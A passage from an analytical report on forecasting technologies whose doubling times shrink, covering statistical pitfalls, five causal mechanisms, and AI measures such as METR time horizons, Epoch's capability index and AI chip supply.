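| Doubles for the last 5 years, then returns | 9.8-fold | 2.5-fold |

If the faster rate either lasts or returns to the old one, the recent rate gives a smaller average squared error only when the chance of lasting is above about 73%. A weighted average of the two rates would do better than either, but choosing the weights also requires estimating how often accelerations last.

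Five fast years are also weak evidence that the underlying rate has changed. In this example, the difference between the two average rates is 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.1. A difference of about two standard errors would be fair evidence of a change if the forecaster had chosen the dates in advance, but it is much weaker evidence if the forecaster searched the series for its fastest five years.

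Technologies that improve faster are harder to forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that K, the standard deviation of the random yearly changes in log cost, rose with the rate of improvement, roughly as 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly fall in log cost. For a cost that halves every year, K is about 0.55, and the typical error in a ten-year forecast is about 8-fold with twenty years of data and 20-fold with five.

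Their DNA sequencing data show how wide the forecast range can be. Over 13 yearly figures, the cost fell by an average of 0.84 natural log units a year, with K at 0.83. Extending that average for ten years gives a 4,400-fold fall, with a typical error of about 35-fold in either direction. Genome costs fell roughly 15-fold in the decade after 2011, which would have been about 1.6 typical errors from the forecast, a large but not extraordinary miss.

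*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when Moore's law overestimated or underestimated progress, Wright's law usually did the same, by a similar amount. Switching from one formula to the other therefore offers little protection against forecast errors.

Forecasts based on long averages can also underestimate progress. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which both experts and formulas tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. The review also reports that a long trend succeeded in one case, where a Moore's law forecast based on processors from 1970 to 2014 gave ranges that contained all the transistor counts from 2014 to 2018.

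### How selection distorts both kinds of survey

Fifteen sharp changes in 38 trends is a rate of 39%, but the researchers were looking for sudden progress, so the rate among all technologies could be much lower. If only 50 of 1,000 technologies had ever changed pace sharply, the true rate would be 5%. But if people suggested 15 of those 50 and 23 of the other 950 for the survey, its rate would still be 39%, about eight times the true one.

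The same problem distorts estimates of how often accelerations last. Suppose that half of the 50 accelerations lasted and half soon faded. People might remember 12 of the 25 that lasted, because these changed an industry, but only 3 of the 25 that faded. A survey of those 15 would suggest that 80% of accelerations last. A survey of famous disappointments would underestimate the share.

AI Impacts acknowledges the first bias and describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. The number of jumps also varies with the type of metric. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in metrics for product features, such as ship size, and 0.7 in all other metrics. The three metrics closest to a technology's overall value had no jumps, but they were also the hardest to measure. Several trends also share events. For instance, the first non-stop transatlantic flight caused a jump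 in both passenger speed and the speed of military deliveries.

Farmer and Lafond used data with different biases. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. This makes steady improvement look more common than it is. Of the remaining 53, 39 were chemicals or metals, most of which improved by less than 10% a year. Only five improved by more than 30% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Many series had only 15 or 20 yearly figures, and a large group ended around 1972 because they came from a single book. Series that short rarely cover the years before a break, the fast period and the decade after it.

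Short series also make it hard to detect slow acceleration. Based on century-long computing records, Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less.

### What a fair sample would need

Researchers would have to choose technologies before seeing their graphs, for instance by drawing products at random from old trade catalogues or price statistics. The list would need to include products that later failed or disappeared. Researchers would also have to choose a measure for each product in advance, preferably one that reflects what users pay for, and count closely related measures as a single case.

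They would also need a fixed test for a break and perhaps ten years of data on each side of the break. The test would have to account for searching many possible dates, as Aizcorbe and colleagues' test for chip prices did. Technologies that accelerated too recently to have a known outcome would have to be counted as accelerations but left out of the count of outcomes.

Such a sample would have to be large. If 5% of technologies accelerate sharply at some point, 38 random trends would contain about two cases, and 1,000 would contain about 50. Even with 50 cases, if half of the accelerations lasted, the estimate of that share would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

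## Theories of why doubling times shrink

Past accelerations are too few, and too oddly selected, to show reliably how a new one is likely to turn out. A forecaster can instead ask what is driving the new one, because at least five mechanisms can shorten a doubling time and they lead to different outcomes.

### A new technology replaces an old one

Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which performance grows exponentially at first and then levels off near a limit. In the most common version, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is:

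growth rate = r × (1 − y / K)

Here y is performance, K is the limit and r is the initial growth rate. When performance reaches half the limit, the growth rate has halved, so the doubling time is twice its initial value. A single S-curve therefore never speeds up on a logarithmic scale. A series speeds up when users switch from a technology near its limit to one still far from its own.

Suppose an old technology has a limit of 100, doubles every two years at first and reaches half its limit in year 10. A new one has a limit of 10,000, doubles every year at first and reaches half its limit in year 20. The last column shows the value of whichever technology is better at the time.

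| Year | Old technology | New technology | Doubling time over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.01 | |
| 4 | 11 | 0.15 | 2.1 years |
| 8 | 33 | 2.4 | 2.5 years |
| 12 | 67 | 39 | 4.0 years |
| 16 | 89 | 588 | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 97 | 5,000 | 1.3 years |
| 24 | 99 | 9,412 | 4.4 years |

The doubling time drops abruptly, holds for a while, then lengthens as the new technology nears its limit, unless another replacement arrives. The signs of this pattern are a slowdown just before the drop and a flattening in each technology's separate record. Tracking the new technology while it is still inferior gives some warning. Between years 8 and 12 it improved 16-fold, while the best available performance only doubled. Hard disks, with their new reading heads, fit this pattern well.

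A successor also needs funding. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* traces the airspeed record through three or four generations of engines, each with its own limit. The record stands at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to develop the next generation.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply S-curves to the time horizon of AI agents. They prove that several S-curves multiplied together, with evenly spaced midpoints, can look like one long exponential before they level off. Multiplying the curves adds their growth rates, so three identical curves start at three times the growth rate of one, then fall to twice, once and finally zero. That product only ever slows down. The formula they fit to the data is different:

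time horizon ∝ base ability × (1 + reasoning)

"Reasoning" here is the ability that models gain from training to work through a problem before they answer. Because of the 1 in the bracket, reasoning has little effect while it is small. When reasoning is 0.01, it contributes 1% of its own growth rate to the total growth rate. At 1 it contributes half, and at 9 it contributes 90%. Growth under this formula can therefore speed up before it slows down.

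### A fast component overtakes a slow one

The same thing happens in any total that contains a small, fast-growing part. Take a quantity that doubles every 24 months and add one that starts a thousand times smaller but doubles every 6 months:

total = 2^(t/24) + 0.001 × 2^(t/6)

with t in months. The growth rate of the total is the average of the two growth rates, weighted by each component's share.

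| Month | Total | Share of the fast component | Doubling time of the total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 23.9 |
| 40 | 3.3 | 3% | 22.0 |
| 60 | 6.7 | 15% | 16.4 |
| 80 | 20 | 51% | 9.5 |
| 100 | 122 | 85% | 6.7 |
| 120 | 1,081 | 97% | 6.1 |
| 160 | 106,630 | 99.9% | 6.0 |

The doubling time hardly seems to change for more than three years. The two components are equal when 2^(t/8) reaches 1,000, at about month 80, and most of the change comes between months 54 and 105, as the fast component's share rises from 10% to 90%. The doubling time then settles at 6 months and can't go lower, because a total never grows faster than its fastest part. Plotting the components separately on a logarithmic scale shows that the shift in their shares is the cause, since each is a straight line with a constant doubling time.

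The historical example is world output, in which industry overtook farming. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, explains that in Robin Hanson's model every component already existed two million years ago but was too small to notice. Hanson used the pattern of past components to predict another, with a doubling time measured in days. That prediction needs support from outside the model, because the sum of the known components gives no information about one that nobody has yet observed.

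### Spending grows faster than the budget it comes from

Developers can speed up a technology's growth by spending a larger share of their budget on it. Suppose performance per dollar improves 40% a year and the budget grows 10% a year. Suppose also that spending on the technology starts at 0.1% of the budget and cannot go above 20%.

| Phase | Growth in spending a year | Growth in total performance a year | Doubling time |
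|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps pace with the budget | 10% | 54% | 19 months |
| Spending doubles every year | 100% | 180% | 8 months |
| Spending has reached its ceiling | 10% | 54% | 19 months |

The fast phase lasts 8.9 years because spending has to grow 200-fold relative to the budget, and the ratio of spending to budget rises by a factor of 2 / 1.1 each year. Even if the ceiling were 2% of the budget instead of 20%, the fast phase would still last five years.

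*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) describes a more gradual limit, in which an acceleration weakens in proportion to the share of a scarce resource already in use. When half the resource is in use, the acceleration is half as strong. But if use doubles every year, it grows from 10% of the resource to all of it in 3.3 years, so the slowdown gives little warning.

If a metric is doubling faster but performance per dollar has stayed on its old trend, increased spending explains the acceleration. AI training compute is the main example. The doubling time may not fully return to its old length if part of the extra spending pays for research that improves performance per dollar.

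### Progress feeds back into its own growth rate

Progress can also supply the means for further progress. The standard equation is:

dy/dt = c·y^(1+e)

The constant c sets the pace, and e is the strength of the feedback (not the mathematical constant 2.718). Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of c·y^e. With e at zero this is ordinary exponential growth, and with e above zero the growth rate rises as y rises. To solve the equation, collect the y terms on one side and integrate from a starting value y₀:

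y^(−1−e) dy = c dt

y^(−e) = y₀^(−e) − e·c·t

y = (y₀^(−e) − e·c·t)^(−1/e)

The right-hand side of the second line falls steadily to zero, and y is then infinite. This happens at:

end date = y₀^(−e) / (e·c) = 1 / (e × initial growth rate)

If y initially grows at 10% a year, the end date is 100 years away when e is 0.1, 20 years when e is 0.5 and 10 years when e is 1. When e is 0.5, successive doublings take 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 and 2.1 years, each 29% shorter than the one before. Nagy and colleagues fitted this hyperbola to century-long records, with e equal to −λ.

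Besides Kremer's point that more people can invent more things, Roodman reviews several explanations for such feedback in the world economy. Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1962 that workers become more productive as investment accumulates, because they learn by doing. Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that denser populations had more reason to improve their farming. Roodman also shows that in a standard economic model, steady growth almost never occurs if every input grows through investment of output. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that some input, such as population, grows at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on output.

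His estimate of e for world output since 10,000 BCE is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. Even with random shocks, the chance that output never becomes infinite in his model is about 1 in 10^69. The chance is that small because the feedback in the model's equation never weakens, so it is not a credible probability for the real economy.

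The input that takes longest to increase must run out first. Suppose that in the example with e at 0.5, progress depends on factories, and builders can at best double the number of factories every two years. The doubling time of y falls to two years at year 14.2, almost six years before the end date, when y has grown only 12-fold. Growth then settles at that pace if factories keep doubling every two years, and slows if builders run out of sites.

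World population is the best historical example, and its input was births. Open Philanthropy points out that for most of history better farming led to more people, but in the last century women in most of the world had fewer children as living standards rose. Innovation continued, though its gains no longer increased population in the same way.

Feedback should make the growth rate depend on the size of y, whatever the date. A chart of the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of y would then be a straight line with slope e. A setback that reduced y would also reduce its growth rate, which need not happen under the other mechanisms. There must also be evidence of a working link from output to inputs, such as sales that pay for research. Even then, growth need not have an end date. In a 1988 model by Ronald Lee that Roodman describes, growth depends on the logarithms of technology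 and population, so the result is a double exponential, like Kurzweil's, instead of a hyperbola.

### The measurement changes

Sometimes only the measurement speeds up. The table gives four invented examples.

| What changes | Example | True doubling or halving time | Apparent time during the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two series are spliced | Within a year, a new test replaces one that gave the same product a quarter of the score | 24 months | 4.8 months |
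| A list includes only records | Developers go from yearly to quarterly releases within a year | 6 months | 4.4 months |
| Profit margins fall | Over two years, price drops from 3 times cost to 1.5 times | 24 months | 12 months |
| Users adopt late | Buyers two years behind the best technology catch up within a year | 12 months | 4 months |

When developers switch from yearly to quarterly releases, the average age of the best available model falls from six months to six weeks. The switch therefore adds 4.5 months of progress to the 12 that developers make anyway. Epoch AI checks for this effect by drawing a sloping line between successive records instead of holding the old record flat until the next release.

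In all four examples the doubling time later returns to its true value. Memory chips, whose makers cut their margins in the 1990s, are a well-documented case. Measuring the same product by the old and new methods can expose the problem, as can looking for the acceleration in an independent series.

An uneven scale can also make steady progress look fast in one range. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes. Suppose the time horizon normally doubles every six months, but difficulty rises only a quarter as fast in that range. Steady progress would then cover the 3.9 doublings from 2 to 30 minutes in less than six months instead of almost two years. Fitting methods can also change a trend's slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a setting that tended to lower the 50% time horizons of weak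 models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend steeper.

### Why the causes look alike at first

While an acceleration is under way, all five causes produce a line that bends upwards on a logarithmic scale. Extrapolating from that bend can be misleading. In the two-component example, the doubling time of the total falls from 16.4 months in month 60 to 9.5 in month 80. By month 108 it is 6.4 months and has almost stopped changing. A straight-line extrapolation of the fall between months 60 and 80 would have the doubling time reach zero around month 108, making the total infinite.

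Several causes can operate together. A new technology combined with late adoption in genome sequencing and with feedback in book production. Processor prices fell faster in the 1990s partly because new chip generations came sooner and partly because profit margins fell. In each case, the evidence used to separate the causes comes from outside the data series, such as lists of machines in use or company accounts.

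### What statistics can detect early

Climate researchers have faced the same statistical problem, because a change in the rate of warming bends a plot of temperature just as a change in doubling time bends a logarithmic plot of a technology metric. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that if a series accelerates smoothly, a test for a break will, with enough data, reject a constant rate and report a break date anyway. The test can therefore show that the rate changed, but not that it changed suddenly.

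*The kinematics of global warming* (2026) notes that a fit made of straight segments assumes zero acceleration after the break instead of estimating it. So a forecaster who fits two straight lines to a technology metric can't cite the second line as evidence that the doubling time has settled.

Testing a series every month creates false alarms, because some month will eventually look unusual by chance. Vera-Valdés tested temperature records that began in 1970, extending them one month at a time from 1990 to 2025, and set a stricter threshold to allow for all 432 tests. A single test on the full data found acceleration in all five major temperature records. With the stricter threshold and the paper's preferred curve, the tests detected it in only three, the earliest in mid-2023. Even 56 years of monthly data, far more measurements than most technology series have, could not establish the shape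 of the acceleration. When the curve's exponent was estimated from the data, the estimates ranged from 3.4 to 4.7 in four records, with standard errors of about 2, and hit the maximum allowed value of 10 in the fifth.

Information criteria, such as the one Nagy and colleagues used, can compare curves only if the errors are all measured on the same scale. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to time horizons, and its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in task lengths, so the few longest horizons dominated the result, whereas METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of those lengths. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

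A stricter approach is to hide the later data and see which curve predicts it best. Epoch AI did this for eight curves, judging them mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the best one. The data may contain no information about a hyperbola's end date. When *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted a curve with a finite end date, the estimated date barely moved from the analysis's starting assumption.

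*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 AI tests into a single scale and simulated a sudden doubling of the rate of progress to test how quickly its method would detect an acceleration. The method usually detected it within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that contained none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Applied to real AI models, it found that progress was 1.95 times faster after April 2024, just short of the paper's twofold threshold.

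Orban reports much lower error rates for a method for detecting "jolts", periods in which the third derivative of a capability is positive. In low-noise simulations, it detected 95% of real jolts and gave false alarms in 5% of simulations without one. With high noise, the figures were 85% and 15%.

An alarm's reliability also depends on how common real accelerations are. Suppose 10 of every 100 periods contain one, and that Ho and colleagues' method catches all 10.

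| Method | Real accelerations detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orban, low noise | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |
| Orban, high noise | 8.5 | 13.5 | 39% |
| Ho and colleagues | 10 | 34 | 23% |

The two methods were tested on different simulated data, so the table does not show which is better. Orban's method also tests for a positive third derivative rather than a shrinking doubling time. A plain exponential has a positive third derivative at every date, but its doubling time never changes. Orban acknowledges this and calls the condition necessary but not sufficient for doubling times to shrink. It isn't necessary either, because 1 + t² has a third derivative of zero and its doubling time shrinks until t = 1.

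Third derivatives are also very sensitive to noise. Estimating one from four equally spaced measurements combines them in the proportions 1, −3, 3 and −1, which multiplies the typical error of a single measurement by √20, or about 4.5. A more direct test is whether the logarithm of the quantity curves upwards. This test combines only three measurements, in the proportions 1, −2 and 1, and multiplies the error by about 2.4. Orban's paper does not test real data, because long and consistent enough records of AI capabilities were not available.

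### Forecasts with and without a cause

Astral Codex Ten argues that the best forecasts come from understanding the process behind a trend, but that people who don't understand it should expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. This rule of thumb is known as Lindy's law. In the version used there, the chance that a trend of age a ends within the next x years is:

x / (a + x)

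AI has been scaling up since about 2019, which gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The essay also lists trends that forecasters kept expecting to flatten, including falling birth rates and the growth of solar power. It puts the S-curve from Ge and colleagues first. The curve's midpoint of June 2025 implied that growth in time horizons was already slowing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* cites their paper as an example of "exponential blindness", the habit of repeatedly underestimating AI progress.

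People who reject this kind of extrapolation reply that a trend line gives no reason for the trend to continue. The prediction from Lindy's law also depends on when someone applies it. A critic who applied it every day of a play's run would predict on the last night that the run was only half over.

The choice of starting date matters just as much. In 2009, when Kryder and Kim assumed that disk density would keep growing by 40% a year until 2020, density had been rising for 53 years. By Lindy's law, the trend had a 17% chance of ending by 2020, or a 65% chance if the trend is dated from 2003, when growth had last changed pace. The essay measures a trend's age from its last change of shape, so 65% is the right figure. By the same rule, an acceleration that began two years ago has an even chance of ending within two more years.

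Extrapolation can be useful even when the cause of a trend is unknown. Farmer and Lafond made thousands of forecasts from past costs alone, and the errors were about as large as their model predicted. Causal arguments also have a mixed record, since disk engineers had passed several supposed physical limits before the thermal limit held. But extrapolation is weakest just after an acceleration, when the old and new rates give very different forecasts and the series alone gives no basis for choosing between them. Information about the cause may be available well before the series makes the choice clear. In the spending example, the doubling time takes almost nine years to return to 19 months, but the developers' accounts would show within the first year that performance per dollar was not improving any faster than before.

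## AI measures that sped up after 2022

Several measures of AI have sped up since 2022. The causes are partly known, but the records after each acceleration are still short.

| Measure | When it sped up | Latest data | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2023 | 2026 | More than two years since the surge ended |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 2024 | November 2026 | About two years |
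| Price of running a model at fixed performance | January 2024 | Early 2025 | About one year |
| Time horizon of AI agents | 2023 or 2024 | November 2026 | Three to four years |
| Anthropic's progress in AI | Late 2025 | October 2026 | About one year |

Processor prices fell fast for about seven years before the decline slowed, and disk density grew fast for more than ten. A few years of steady growth at a new rate therefore can't show whether that rate will last.

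### AI chip supply

Chip sales are the only one of these measures whose growth has clearly slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, doubling every 4.6 months. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Nvidia's new H100 chip led the 2023 surge, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI gives no comparable rate for the years before 2023, so growth may now be faster than, equal to or slower than it was before the surge.

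Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. If the total computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, spending must be growing by about 68% a year (2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68), which accounts for slightly more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a similar figure in February 2026: capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, or grown roughly 60% a year.

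The performance per dollar of AI chips hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, grew to a majority of new spending. Measurements from only one of those periods would show either almost no progress or very fast progress. Manufacturing also limited sales. In 2025, the bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the memory itself.

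In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. This is compatible with sales doubling every nine months, because capacity is a running total of sales and can keep growing quickly for years after sales growth slows. Suppose sales grow sixfold a year until the end of 2023 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards. Capacity then doubles every 6.9 months on average over 2024 and 2025, and its doubling time is still only 8.4 months at the end of 2025.

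### A capability index that rises in a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item-response theory, a method that test designers developed to compare people who answered different questions. A common version of the formula is:

probability of success = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of a question, and a sets how sharply success depends on ability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. Fitting the formula to all models and tests together gives each model an ability score even if it didn't take every test. The scale puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

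A drawback of this approach, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, is that an index point has no meaning outside the index, whereas a time horizon is measured in the hours a person needs to do the task.

The index has no doubling time because its zero is arbitrary. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is a rise of 15% on the current scale, but if the scale were shifted so that the two models scored 30 and 50, the same step would be a rise of 67%. Only points gained per year can be compared across periods.

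On that basis, the rate of progress has more than doubled. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A gain as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 takes 17 months at 14 points a year and 40 months at 6 points a year.

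The index has risen at a faster but constant rate since the break. The date of the break is less certain. In December 2025, Epoch AI dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models were released.

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for the same speedup in four measures and found it in three: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and a combined score on mathematics tests. For these three, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single trend fitted across that jump would exaggerate the change in the underlying rate.

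The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML, showed no speedup. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a real speedup could have gone unnoticed.

All three measures that accelerated depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers began using much more of it at about the time the measures accelerated, and they also let models do more computation for each answer. Epoch AI could not separate these causes, and it warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

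### The price of a fixed level of performance

The cost of running a model has fallen faster than any other cost described so far. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. The median was 200 when Epoch AI used only data from January 2024 onwards.

When a decline speeds up from 50-fold to 200-fold per year, the halving time shortens only from 2.1 months to 1.6. The fastest declines were also the most recent, so they had been tracked for the least time.

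Better chips explain little of the fall in prices. Their performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, which on a logarithmic scale is about a tenth of a 50-fold fall. The rest must come from smaller models that match older, larger ones, more efficient software, or lower profit margins, which can shrink only so far. The prices are per token (a word or part of a word), and reasoning models produce many more tokens for each answer, so the cost of completing a task may have fallen less.

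Epoch AI's headline trends for November 2026 do not include an updated figure for these prices, and it is unclear whether the 1.6-month halving time lasted beyond early 2025.

### METR's doubling times

METR has published time-horizon doubling times for two versions of its task set. The table converts them from days to months, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets where it gave them.

| Models released | Original tasks (March 2025) | Revised tasks (January 2026) |
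|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 6.4 (5.3–7.3) | 6.5 |
| From 2023 | 5.4 (4.2–6.9) | 4.3 (3.5–5.3) |
| From 2024 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

METR rounds the doubling time for the whole period to seven months. That figure includes the faster years, so time horizons must have doubled more slowly than that before 2023.

The doubling time is shorter when the starting date is later, whichever set of tasks METR used. But the two columns differ by about a fifth for the same years, because the new tasks changed the estimates in opposite directions for old and recent models. The revision increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

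ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes the doubling time. No one has tested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too low relative to those for short tasks, and the true trend is steeper than the published one.

The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes does not seem to explain the acceleration. The best models passed through it in 2023 and 2024, and METR's revised estimates show faster growth afterward. The horizon doubled every 5.7 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (60 minutes), then every 3.7 months until Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 (320 minutes).

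### Readings at the limit of the task set

In early 2026, AI models' time horizons outgrew the tasks used to measure them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR first published a figure of about 14.5 hours, then corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. At one doubling every 4.3 months, that correction equals about five weeks of progress.

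The statistical uncertainty was far larger. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra considered this prediction much too conservative.

Such wide intervals are unavoidable when a model succeeds on nearly every task. The fitted success curve then falls to 50% at task lengths with almost no data, so a few lucky or unlucky runs can move that point a long way. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

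*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's results from a new set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that AI models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

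That is the same doubling time METR's original tasks gave for models released from 2024 onwards, and somewhat longer than the 2.9 months from its revised tasks. The fast growth has therefore continued through most of 2026, but the doubling time shows no sign of shrinking further. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed again.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

The November update also covered work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

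In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the benchmark trend greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. He compares horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from the Epoch index, with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Critics have replied that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, which would lower the measured horizons.

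A constant gap would not affect the doubling time. A horizon 33 times shorter is five doublings behind, or about 22 months at the faster rate, but it grows just as quickly. METR similarly found exponential trends in other fields, at quite different levels. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, based on OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the acceleration is partly confined to benchmarks, but four months of data from one company are not enough to establish this.

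### Exponential and hyperbolic fits

In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted its data on models released since early 2019 much better than a hyperbola or a straight line on a linear scale. METR also rejected a logistic curve, because growth had not slowed and the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about where it will level off.

Most of the fast growth came after that test, so the test is weak evidence about the present trend. Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of eight curves, which included a hyperbola and, for time horizons, a double exponential, is more informative. The two-line fit did best across the three accelerating measures, but several curved fits predicted almost as well, so the comparison only slightly favours one break over continuous acceleration.

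### Reasons to expect a slowdown or a further acceleration

Some forecasters expected horizons to return to the seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute. While that share was small, developers could increase it many times over without much larger budgets. If reinforcement learning compute starts at 1% of training compute and grows 25-fold a year while the total grows fivefold, it makes up half of the total after 2.4 years. It then can't grow much faster than the total, so the doubling time of reinforcement learning compute must lengthen from 2.6 months to about five.

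This pattern occurs when spending outgrows its budget. Even if time horizons returned to their old growth rate, they would stay ahead of the old trend. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would make them about 11 times longer than on that trend, a lead of two years. METR's 3.6-month doubling time for November 2026 shows no sign of the slowdown so far.

The case for further acceleration depends on AI systems speeding up the research that improves them. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Progress in that earlier period had already sped up with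 reasoning models, so the estimate implies a second acceleration. Anthropic's gains on the Epoch index had also roughly doubled in speed since October 2025.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress due to AI alone. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026. They now expect AI systems that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. One of their simpler methods, which extends the recent rate in a straight line, gives the same year, so the forecast does not depend entirely on AI accelerating progress further.

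Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the Epoch index, which has risen by a steady 14 points a year. One explanation is that the index trend follows the best model from any company, so a company that starts behind can improve faster than the trend for a while. Another is that the trend line covers little more than two years, which is too short for one faster year to bend it much.

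### From a 12-hour horizon to a work month

The 12-hour horizon of February 2026 can serve as a starting point for comparing three possibilities: a return to the old doubling time of seven months, a constant 4.3 months, and a doubling time that starts at 4.3 months and shrinks by 10% with each doubling. A work month is about 167 hours, so reaching it takes:

log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8 doublings

At a constant rate, the time needed is the number of doublings, n, multiplied by the doubling time. Under the 10% rule it is:

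4.3 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

| Horizon | Doublings | Months at the old rate | Months at the new rate | Months under the 10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work week (40 hours) | 1.7 | 12 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Work month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 27 | 16 | 14 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 52 | 32 | 23 |
| About six work years (12,288 hours) | 10 | 70 | 43 | 28 |

METR reported time horizons of about a work week nine and a half months after Claude Opus 4.6 came out. That is sooner than the old rate predicts, but the evidence is weak because the 12-hour starting point has a wide interval. The result also doesn't distinguish a constant doubling time of 4.3 months from the 10% rule, since their predictions differ by only about ten days at that point.

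The constant-rate projection and the one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last reach a work month only two months apart. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the starting point covers 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at the new rate, so a two-month difference would be too small to detect. After ten doublings the gap is 15 months. The 10% projection becomes infinite after 43 months, in September 2029, when the constant-rate projection completes its tenth doubling.

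The two fast possibilities therefore clearly differ only at horizons of about a work year. Measuring horizons that long the way METR measured shorter ones would mean paying professionals to spend a year on each task.
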